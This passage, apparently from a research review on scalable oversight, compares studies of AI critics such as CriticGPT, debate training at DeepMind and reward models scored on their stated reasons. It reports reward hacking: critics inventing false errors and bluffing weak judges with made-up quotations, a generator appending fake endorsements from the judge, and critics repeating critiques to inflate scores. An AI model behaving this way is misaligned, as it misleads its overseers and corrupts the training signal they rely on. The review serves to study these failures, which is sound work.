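These teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they had fewer nitpicks and invented problems. For a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer spurious claims than any of the model-only settings OpenAI tried. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time.

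The contractors deleted more than they added, so they worked mainly as a filter. Scalable oversight is meant to produce this division of labor. But they didn't filter out every bad complaint, and the teams' critiques still had more of them than critiques the contractors wrote alone. OpenAI also acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

Tufano and colleagues got a less encouraging result with 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs and asked each developer to review three programs, which 18 of the 29 did. Developers reviewed one program from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4, which had no special training as a critic, and one with a review that named every planted issue. They kept 89% of the issues in the GPT-4 reviews, and their final reviews were much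 longer than the ones they wrote from scratch, at about 28 sentences against 16. But they found a median of 50% of the planted issues both with GPT-4's review and from scratch.

The AI reviews already included 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers who used them added very little. They mostly looked at the lines the AI had commented on. The additional issues the AI raised were less severe than the planted ones, averaging 1.6 out of 3 compared with 2.2. In one comment, the AI called a piece of logic sound and then suggested that it "might benefit from comments". The AI also missed a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

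The AI's help didn't save measurable time either. Reviews took 56 minutes on average with it and 42 without it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. CriticGPT had learned to look for serious bugs, while Tufano and colleagues asked GPT-4 only for a "detailed code review". OpenAI's raters judged how comprehensive a whole critique was, while Tufano and colleagues counted particular planted issues. Either way, being able to delete comments doesn't make a person a reliable filter. Developers who keep nearly every comment leave the critic's nitpicks in the review, and if the critic learns from their choices, training would count those nitpicks as successes.

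OpenAI never tested the last step in its argument, that better critiques would lead to better training for ChatGPT. It was too expensive to collect ratings with and without the critic, train a model on each set and compare the results. McAleese and colleagues noted that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce its own, which could harm training if those biases were consistent.

### Why the critic became more cautious

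The headline results describe CriticGPT after a final search step, which made its critiques longer again, to about four comments on average. To see what the ratings taught it, we need the version that had only been through reinforcement learning. On natural bugs, that version compared with two versions of ChatGPT like this:

| CriticGPT after reinforcement learning alone, compared with | Precision | Recall |
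|---|---|---|
| The ChatGPT that OpenAI was using in production | Higher | Lower |
| A ChatGPT trained about as much as CriticGPT | Higher | Higher |

In the first comparison, the critic seems to have learned to leave out uncertain comments, but part of the result could come from how OpenAI measured mistakes. The form asked whether a critique had at least one nitpick or fake problem, so a critic could look more precise just by making fewer comments. If each comment independently has a 20% chance of being bad, 49% of critiques with three comments will have at least one bad comment, compared with 74% of critiques with six.

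The second comparison is more informative. Production ChatGPT was trained with much more data and computing power than CriticGPT, so OpenAI trained another ChatGPT on a scale closer to CriticGPT's, and even chose the version that was best at catching planted bugs. CriticGPT still had higher precision and higher recall. It can't have achieved this just by making fewer criticisms, because it would then have caught fewer problems.

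The best-supported explanation for CriticGPT's lower recall is that it had less training than ChatGPT, since the gap disappeared when the two models had similar amounts of training. The amount of training doesn't explain its higher precision, because CriticGPT was more precise than both versions of ChatGPT. Something about training on critiques made its complaints more accurate.

The planted bugs are a plausible cause. They gave raters a clear reason to prefer a critique that found a serious problem over one that listed trivial ones, and critics trained without them did badly. But OpenAI didn't report which kinds of error those critics made, so we can't tell whether the planted bugs specifically reduced nitpicks and invented problems or just made the critic better overall.

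The instruction to avoid nitpicks is also a plausible explanation, and it would directly affect the ranking that trained the reward model. But OpenAI never trained a critic without that instruction, so its comparisons can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the planted bugs.

The planted bugs also seem to have taught CriticGPT to overlook some errors. Compared with ChatGPT, it did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic rewarded mainly for finding the kinds of bugs contractors like to plant would learn to leave out some nitpicks, but also real flaws that no contractor had thought to plant.

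CriticGPT therefore shows that human ratings don't inevitably make a critic complain more, even when most of the training answers are flawed. It's weaker evidence about ratings in general, because these raters usually knew about a serious bug before they read the first critique. People who rate critiques of ordinary answers don't have that advantage, and OpenAI's attempt to train on such ratings went badly.

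## What does a critic learn when it is rewarded for convincing a judge that an answer is wrong?

In debate training, the critic is rewarded when a judge who has read its critique decides against the answer, whereas OpenAI's raters scored CriticGPT's critiques directly. In the main experiment of this kind, the critic often admitted early in training that an answer was right, but it rarely did so by the end.

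Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a method for questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents argue in front of a judge, and each earns a reward only by winning. They hoped that telling the truth would be the easiest way to win. In their version, both agents state an answer, and the two answers may be the same. Several recent experiments use a simpler setup in which a generator answers and a critic responds.

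### What a false complaint earns

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward instead of a person. Their judge votes eight times on each answer. The generator earns r, the share of votes it receives, and the critic earns 1 − r. The two rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game, in which each player can gain only what the other loses.

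If a right answer would get all eight votes when the critic concedes, conceding earns the critic 0. A false complaint earns it 1/8 if it flips one vote and 0 if it flips none, so the critic loses nothing by trying. This means the penalty k for getting caught, in the earlier formula for the value of an extra claim, is zero. A failed complaint can lower the critic's reward only if the judge already had doubts, because a bad objection may make the answer look more likely to be right.

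The critic's best move depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose the critic gets this many of the eight votes (the numbers are made up):

| What the critic writes | Answer is wrong | Answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| A concession | 3 | 0 |
| The actual error | 7 | (there isn't one) |
| A false complaint | 4 | 1 |

Debate training rewards a critic for finding real flaws, because naming the actual error earns the most when the answer is wrong. But when the answer is right, the critic can earn a reward only by making a false complaint. If three in four answers are right, a critic that names real errors and otherwise concedes averages a reward of 0.22 per answer, while one that names real errors and invents errors in the right answers averages 0.31.

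False complaints also supply a larger share of the critic's reward as the generator improves, because there are fewer real errors to find and each invented one still earns the same reward. In this example, they supply 30% of the second critic's reward when 75% of the answers are right, and 56% when 90% are right.

### From conceding to nitpicking

Kenton and colleagues used one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, as both generator and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

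Both debaters could reason privately first, and the judge saw only what they wrote afterwards. The judge's instructions were to decide whether the final answer was right and to ignore persuasive language. They also included a warning that the critic would look for flaws "even if the solution is correct".

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias toward long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adds that accuracy collapsed during these runs. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over the limit.

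Under these limits, the critic developed two main strategies. One was to point out steps the generator had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, which often persuaded the judge. The other was to nitpick the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The nitpicks rarely won a majority of the votes, but they occasionally won some. This gave the critic a reason to keep nitpicking, since even one vote in eight is a higher reward than the zero it would get for conceding.

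Telling the critic to be honest didn't stop it from nitpicking when it was rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions and ignore minor issues. Another prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Kenton and colleagues found the same adversarial, nitpicking behavior with both. However, only one of the four main debate runs used the second prompt, and they compared the two by reading transcripts, so they could have missed subtler differences.

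In one of the printed debates, the task was to find every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by the same ratio. The generator, called Alice in the debate, correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic replied that "Alice is wrong" and that she had contradicted herself about the case where the first term is zero. She had not contradicted herself, because she had ruled that case out on the grounds that its terms, 0, 1 and 2/3, aren't a geometric sequence.

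The critic called this invented problem the "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions. The instructions also asked it to confirm correct answers, but it didn't do so here. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with the generator.

The critic could also have nitpicked without saying anything false. When x is 1/4, the terms are −2, 0 and 0, so the ratio is 0, which some textbooks don't allow in a geometric sequence.

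In another debate from about the same stage of training, the critic found a real error. The generator had minimized an expression by assuming that a sum could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that at this bound a cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three. The objection was correct and decisive, and it fit within the 100-word limit.

So training didn't stop the critic from finding real errors. But Kenton and colleagues don't report how many of its complaints were real, trivial or invented, so we don't know its precision or recall. The evidence that it learned to nitpick comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts.

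### When the judge can't check

The critic behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge. They turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic now relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid complaints were almost all about copying mistakes.

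This is what we would expect from the critic's reward. A judge that can work through the algebra gives a real error many more votes than an invented one. If the judge can't tell them apart, both get about the same number of votes, and an invented error takes less work to produce.

The researchers also told the players to mislead the judge. A generator told to give wrong answers soon started solving the problems properly instead. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors, and training didn't correct this. The reward can explain both results, because right answers usually win votes, and fabricated errors also won votes from this judge. Together with the failure of the Honest Broker prompt, these results suggest that a model keeps following an instruction only if the reward doesn't work against it.

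A weak judge can also preserve the opposite fault, in which a critic agrees with false answers. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed this habit more slowly when the judge penalized it less often.

Judges may also check less because a critic is present. For *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems without training any of them. In each pair, a stronger model played both generator and critic, and a weaker one judged. The critic was free to agree with the answer. The researchers compared these debates with "consultancy", in which the generator defends its answer and nobody criticizes it.

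In three of the five pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The judges in those three accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

The judges in those two pairs seem to have taken the critic's word for things. Elasky and colleagues reviewed verdicts that turned out to be correct and recorded how often the judge had done its own checking:

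| Judge | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The three judges that improved | 78–100% | 91–100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The two weaker judges reportedly treated a critique as testimony to summarize instead of a claim to verify. As with human raters, invented problems earn a critic more reward when the judge checks less, so a critic trained against such a judge would have a strong incentive to invent them.

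Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In the two pairs that failed, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its critiques may have been of little use to the judge.

The critics in this study mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers and seldom made up objections. They were not rewarded for winning an argument and were free to agree. The DeepMind critic also conceded often until training changed its behavior. Both results suggest that a critic can start out agreeing too readily, and that debate training pushes it toward objecting too much.

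### A better generator and a worse critic

The debate training still did what its designers wanted. As a baseline, Kenton and colleagues trained a generator on the judge's votes with no critic. The judge's approval kept rising, but the generator's accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator had learned to fool the judge, often by adding commentary written as if it came from the judge or the critic. It was doing this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete.

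One of the generator's solutions was for a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. It gave the answer as 128, but the right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed the last letter before lunch or received it at any point afterwards. The solution ended with a long series of made-up endorsements from a judge and a critic, including "Easy win," and the real judge accepted it.

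With a critic in training, the generator didn't develop these habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts. Its best accuracy on new problems was also a little higher:

| How the generator learned | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a debate | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. The gain is only about two points, based on three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. With debate, accuracy stayed near its best level, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely correlated with the truth as before. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its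 peak is safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. Even if the critic lied, they would consider the method to be working correctly if the generator's answers improved. But they were disappointed that the critic argued with capital letters and claims of "irrefutable" flaws, which they described as hacking the judge.

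That tradeoff is reasonable for someone who wants a better generator, but bad for someone who wants a critic to review code or help human raters, because they would use the part that the DeepMind team throws away.

Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate even as the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques and reward hacking got worse.

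These two results are compatible because the generator can improve as long as it gets more reward for right answers than for wrong ones. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic cuts these figures to 40% and 10%. If three quarters of the answers are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 80% to 52.5%. But the judge is still 30 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so training still favors right answers. A more accurate generator therefore isn't evidence that the critic is honest.

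Kenton and colleagues think the difference between the two studies comes partly from the problems. The other study used easier problems, most of which its 30-billion-parameter Qwen model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why the model's developers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). The two studies also used different models and judges, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

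### Why honest criticism was supposed to win

Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that's true, a debater who lies will face a convincing refutation and lose. Honest argument should then win at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Training two copies of a model against each other might find such an equilibrium, as it has in games like Go.

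Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The objection sounds decisive until the second agent answers it, so they wanted a debate to continue until one side had nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier.

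In the DeepMind team's main experiment, the debate stops after the objection. The generator chooses a solution x and the critic chooses a critique y. Write H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge accepts x as the answer to question q after reading both, and 0 if not. The generator is sure to win only if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means there is a solution that the judge will accept no matter what the critic writes. For the game to reward the truth, the judge must accept a correct solution whatever the critique, and every wrong solution must have at least one critique that makes the judge reject it. A weak judge breaks the first condition if some false complaint can make it reject a correct solution. The generator then does best with whatever solution is hardest to attack, and the critic does best by finding that complaint.

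A perfect judge wouldn't make the critic honest either. When an answer is right, the critic would earn 0 whether it conceded or made a false complaint, because failed complaints aren't penalized. Training therefore wouldn't favor either response.

The original proposal had two features that would help here. The second agent could give the same answer as the first, so it didn't have to attack an answer it believed. And according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were supposed to vote automatically against any debater they caught lying. Under that rule, if lies are easier to refute than the truth, the best debaters would never lie. But Kenton and colleagues' judge decides only whether the generator's final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, a critic that lied about the reason should still win.

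The focus on the final answer also makes the judge's job harder. A critic may correctly point out that a step is unjustified even though the answer is right. To tell that this nitpick doesn't affect the answer, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Training also has to reach the honest equilibrium, if there is one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate can produce honest models, on the explicit condition that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. The argument also allows occasional wrong answers only where they can't do unacceptable harm.

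Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of an equilibrium by having generators and critics from slightly different stages of training play each other. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the generator after about 40%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies, which suggests that play had stabilized. But the critic was still nitpicking late in training, so stable play doesn't guarantee honest criticism.

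In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had trouble getting their models to learn anything useful. They trained a "prover" to break a claim into smaller ones and an "estimator" to give the probability that each is true. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the prover barely changed. They argue that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium even if it has good properties. Their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the model that checked the smaller claims was unreliable, so this is weak evidence about larger systems. The experiment also didn't test whether critics invent problems.

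### Word limits, rebuttals and true labels

Word limits kept the critic from overwhelming the DeepMind judge, probably by giving the judge less to check, but they don't change the reward for a false complaint. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the generator's accuracy held up.

Some real errors take more than 100 words to explain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that a word limit strict enough to prevent hacking may also keep the critic from making substantive criticisms. Such a limit could therefore reduce nitpicking but increase the number of missed flaws, which the team did not measure.

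A rebuttal lets the generator answer the critic before the judge decides. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable and raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level reached by debate with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no improvement.

In one of the printed debates with a rebuttal, the critic asked the weakened judge to "carefully examine" the generator's calculus but didn't name an error, and the calculus had none. The generator replied that its derivative was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. Hints like this are hard to count as invented problems because they don't claim anything that could be false. Under the more adversarial of the two prompts, the critic was told to use such hints when it couldn't find a mistake.

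The critic kept bluffing despite the rebuttal, and the generator began to use bold type, capitals and accusations in its replies. Kenton and colleagues found the better verdicts encouraging but admitted that they had hoped for different behavior.

Other studies disagree about how much rebuttals help. Elasky and colleagues found that removing them made no measurable difference, since almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. They didn't train any models, so rebuttals might still matter during training. The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by sampling many solutions, critiques and rebuttals and favoring those that did best with the judge. In that experiment, which covered only 28 questions, rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

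Arcadia Alignment also found that a critic selected for winning helped the generator no more than an ordinary prompted critic did. If that's true in general, developers could get the benefits of debate without teaching a critic to win. But when Kenton and colleagues tried critics that didn't learn, the results were similar to having no critic or worse. Selecting from a fixed set of samples can't teach a critic a trick that works on every question, as reinforcement learning can, and Arcadia Alignment's estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from selection, so the disagreement remains open.

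False complaints can also hurt the critic that makes them. Arcadia Alignment turned off its critics' private reasoning to reduce costs, so they had to look for errors as they wrote. They often announced and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had become more skeptical and might reject it. An attentive judge can therefore partly penalize false complaints even though the debate reward does not, but a critic that reasons privately can discard its bad guesses before the judge sees them.

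The most direct fix is to stop rewarding the critic for attacking right answers. In the DeepMind team's preliminary tests, allowing the debate to end in a draw did no better than having no critic. Other researchers send each claim to an external validator, which changes the reward more thoroughly. The DeepMind team also used the right answers to train critics in two ways, while keeping the generator fixed.

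In the first test, the critic was rewarded for correctly deciding whether the solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. This makes it less likely that the debate critic objected to right answers only because the model couldn't learn to recognize them. But the debate critic never had this training, so it may not have known its complaints were false.

In the second test, the critic was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict. This reverses the incentive to invent problems, because flipping one of the judge's eight votes against a right answer now lowers the critic's reward by 0.125 instead of raising it. But the critic improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that critiques may have had too little effect on its verdicts. They didn't analyze the critiques from either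 test in detail, so we don't know whether nitpicks and invented problems became rarer.

Both methods need problems with known answers. Where those exist, a developer can train the generator on them directly, which gave the best accuracy. But debate is meant for questions without known answers. A critic trained on mathematics might also be honest on such questions, but the team didn't test this. The first method, the one that worked well, rewards only the critic's verdict, so a critic could get the full reward for rejecting a wrong answer even if it blamed a correct step.

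## Can a critic be rewarded for a correct verdict while giving bad reasons?

Yes, and it happens often. When a right verdict earns a reward, reinforcement learning makes the whole critique more likely, bad reasons included.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, put this formally. If v is the critic's verdict and v* is the right one, a verdict-only reward has the expected value

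P(v = v*)

The critic's reasons don't appear in this expression. Two critics that are right equally often earn the same, whatever reasons they give.

A critic is more often rewarded despite bad reasons when the right verdict is easy to guess. Suppose a critic has sound reasons for 40% of its verdicts, all of which are correct, and guesses the rest at random. With two possible verdicts, 40 of every 100 are right for sound reasons and 30 are right by luck, so 43% of the rewarded critiques have bad reasons. If a model guesses just as often on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, only about 0.15% of its rewarded answers are lucky guesses.

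Models sometimes reach correct mathematical answers through incorrect reasoning, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. A critic can also do better than chance by relying on a trivial feature such as length. If the longer of two answers is better 60% of the time, a critic that always picks the longer one earns the reward 60% of the time.

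### Right choices with flawed critiques

Most of the evidence comes from critics that read two answers, criticize both and pick the better one. Developers call them generative reward models because their choices can serve as the reward for training other models.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested such critics on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two chatbot answers and explained why. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critic's reasons with the human ones. Even when the critics chose the answer people preferred, their critiques were often flawed:

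| Critic | Right choices with a flawed critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained on verdicts | 44.2% |

The paper summarizes the problem as affecting 20–30% of correct choices, but two of these three figures are higher than that. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human one closely enough, so the figures may include some valid reasons that people hadn't mentioned. Gemini also graded its own critiques.

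In one of the paper's examples, the critic compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picked the right answer for being better structured and called both factually correct. The human critic faulted the other answer for historical inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the king's weakness.

The paper's example of a nitpick is about comforting a friend who has lost a job. One answer is sympathetic, while the other tells the friend "don't stress too much." The critic objected that "I'm so sorry to hear" in the sympathetic answer might sound too somber. This objection is arguable, but trivial compared with the human complaint that the other answer dismisses the friend's feelings. The caption presents the critic's choice as correct, but the critic, as printed, picked the dismissive answer. The example therefore shows a critic raising a nitpick instead of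 the real flaw, but it doesn't show a correct verdict supported by bad reasons.

Some newer models do better. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on HelpSteer3, using reference reasons that Gemini 3 Pro had compiled from the human comments. Of the right choices, the share with flawed reasons was 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 37.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini had an advantage, since it wrote the references and did the grading. For RRM-32B, a specialized critic, the share was 59.0%, though it picked the right answer almost as often as Gemini did (74.7% against 78.1%).

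A critic's bad reasons can also harm the models it helps to train. Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose verdicts were about equally accurate, to train copies of the same chatbot. Qwen3-14B gave flawed reasons for 40.0% of its correct verdicts. The chatbot it trained kept improving, while the one trained by RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. This is a single comparison, and the critics differ in other ways too, so bad reasons may not be the whole explanation.

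The gap between correct verdicts and good reasons is much smaller in some tasks. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on hardware designs. Five of these reviewers named a real defect in 97.4% to 100% of the designs they correctly called buggy. A defect in a circuit is probably easier to identify than the reason one chatbot answer is better than another. But the reviewers also often rejected correct designs.

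Developers can't find bad reasons just by checking that they fit the verdict, because an AI judge can argue coherently for a wrong conclusion. *PRIMEAPE* showed people the reasons that AI judges had given for wrong verdicts, without the answers themselves. The readers inferred the judge's wrong verdict 87% of the time and the right one only 2% of the time.

### What verdict-only training does to the reasons

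In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one critic on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons together. They split people's comments into separate reasons and measured the share that each critic also gave. That share started at 25.1%, fell to 21.1% with verdict-only training, and rose to 37.2% when the reward included the reasons. The verdict part of the reward was nearly identical in both runs, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the decline.

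The verdict-only critic's reasons mostly shifted toward vague praise. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found a similar pattern in a word count. Its verdict-trained critic favored words like "comprehensive," "clear" and "helpful," while the critic that also learned from human critiques favored "incorrect," "unusable" and "unrelated."

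Debate training specifically encourages complaints, whereas a verdict reward lets the critic give whatever reasons take the least effort. Those can be praise when the critic is comparing two answers, or an invented error when it has to justify a low score for a mathematical proof. DeepSeek had to close the loophole that allowed invented errors when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2.

Verdict-only training doesn't always make the reasons worse. In Lai and colleagues' experiments on HelpSteer3, it raised the share of correct choices that had flawed reasons from 40.0% to 46.9% in a 14-billion-parameter model but lowered it slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, in an 8-billion-parameter one. *SpeechCritic* (2026) found that verdict rewards could make a critic of recorded speech cite more specific and accurate evidence. Training changes the reasons and the verdict together, so the reasons can improve if better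 ones help the critic reach the right verdict.

### Comparing critiques with human ones

To reward good reasons, a developer needs an automatic way to recognize them. The researchers behind *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested several methods on them. One was to ask a language model directly whether a critique was accurate. Another was to have the model compare the critique with a human critique of the same answers, using either all the human points or only the core ones. The table shows how many of the 49 critiques each method classified correctly, with F1 as the measure of overlap:

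| Scoring model | Asked directly | All human points | Core human points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 37 | 36 |

GPT-5 mini did no better than chance without a human critique, but got 42 right when it had one. OpenAI's raters likewise agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. The test is small and its models are from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how well today's models judge critiques unaided.

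The researchers chose GPT-5 mini to score critiques during training because it was cheaper than Gemini. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the core points of the human critique, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the person found a fatal error, only that error counts.
2. It extracts the core points of the critic's critique.
3. It matches points that make the same claim about the same answer. Each point can match only once.
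4. It calculates precision, recall and F1 from the matches.

The critic then receives this reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unusable format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right verdict, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bonus for good reasons. The critic gets the bonus only when its verdict is right, because wrong verdicts almost always came with bad critiques. When the researchers also gave the bonus for wrong verdicts, the overlap with human critiques stopped improving late in training. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, and the critic began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

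If only core points count, a nitpick doesn't raise the critic's score. But it may not lower the score either, because a scorer that classifies the nitpick as minor will leave it out of the precision calculation.

### Twenty complaints and repeated copies

Suppose the human critique has three core points, and the scorer treats every complaint the critic makes as a core point:

| Critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
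|---|---|---|---|
| 3 complaints, 2 of which match | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 20 complaints, 3 of which match | 100% | 15% | 26% |

If the reward is recall, the list of twenty complaints scores higher, because the 17 unmatched ones don't lower its score. F1 does penalize them, so under that reward the short critique scores higher and the long one misses the bonus.

The researchers first used recall as the reward, and the critic learned to write too many critiques. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The test on 49 critiques hadn't revealed this problem, and the most accurate method in that test was Gemini using recall over all the human points, which got 46 right. A measure can work well on ordinary critiques and still fail once a critic is trained to maximize it.

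Rewarding F1 worked for longer, but late in extended training the critic began repeating identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and its reward for reasons rose while its reward for verdicts fell. The paper doesn't explain why copies scored well, but the scorer may have counted each one as a new match. A critique with one matching point and three others has a precision of 25%. With six copies of the matching point, all counted separately, its precision would appear to be 67% (6/9). The researchers told the scorer to check for repetition first and give a zero to any critique that repeats itself.

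Under some later methods, a critic can again pad its list of reasons without losing marks. Wang and colleagues use average precision, which gives more credit when matching reasons come early but doesn't penalize unmatched reasons at the end. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn human critiques into a checklist and score only the points on it. They call the result an F1 score, but complaints that aren't on the checklist don't affect it. A critique that correctly makes the three core points and then adds 17 invented problems could get full marks from both methods.

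Neither paper reports that its critic exploited this. Li and colleagues' critiques were about as long as those from the comparison methods. But neither score for reasons penalizes a false complaint at the end of a good critique, unless the complaint changes the verdict or contradicts a point on the checklist.

### Stretching human critiques over more data

Human critiques are expensive. The main training set in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* had about 164,000 comparisons, but only 36,255 came with human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained a model called MetaRM to predict the reward the critic would have received if its critique had been compared with a human one. MetaRM is a second copy of the critic's starting model, altered to output a number instead of text. It uses the question, both answers and the critic's critique to make its prediction.

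The critic's writing changes during training, so a fixed MetaRM gradually becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update MetaRM at every step on the comparisons that have human critiques, then use it to score the rest. In a trial where half the data had human critiques, this method worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. Giving the bonus on that half and only the verdict reward on the other half did worse than using only the verdict reward throughout, which the researchers attributed to a conflict between the two rewards.

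MetaRM scores new data without a human critique for comparison, so like CriticGPT's reward model, it relies on the text alone. A critic could learn to get high scores from it for bad reasons. The damage is limited because MetaRM can only add a bonus of up to λ to the reward for a correct verdict.

Adding the reward for reasons improved verdict accuracy modestly, raising the 7-billion-parameter critic's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists. When Li and colleagues reran the method on two other models, it scored about the same as verdict-only training, with 66.3% against 65.9% on one and 67.2% against 67.4% on the other. They were comparing it with their own method, so they had less reason to get the best results from it. Wang and colleagues, who matched individual reasons, reported larger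 gains of about 4 and 6 points.

The evidence that the critiques themselves improve is clearer. In Li and colleagues' method, including the checklist score in the reward cut the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. A critique again counts as unreliable if it doesn't match the human critique, and the training rewarded something close to matching it.

### Real flaws that nobody wrote down

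People miss things, so this scoring can penalize a critic for finding real flaws. If the human critique has two core points and the critic finds both plus two more real ones, its F1 is 67% and it keeps the bonus. If it finds four more real ones, its F1 is exactly 50% and it loses the bonus. A critic that finds only a serious flaw the person overlooked scores zero.

Missing a bonus can have the same effect as a penalty, because the training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same question and makes the below-average ones less likely. If most of the other attempts get the bonus, the algorithm discourages an attempt that misses it, even if its verdict is right and its complaints are true.

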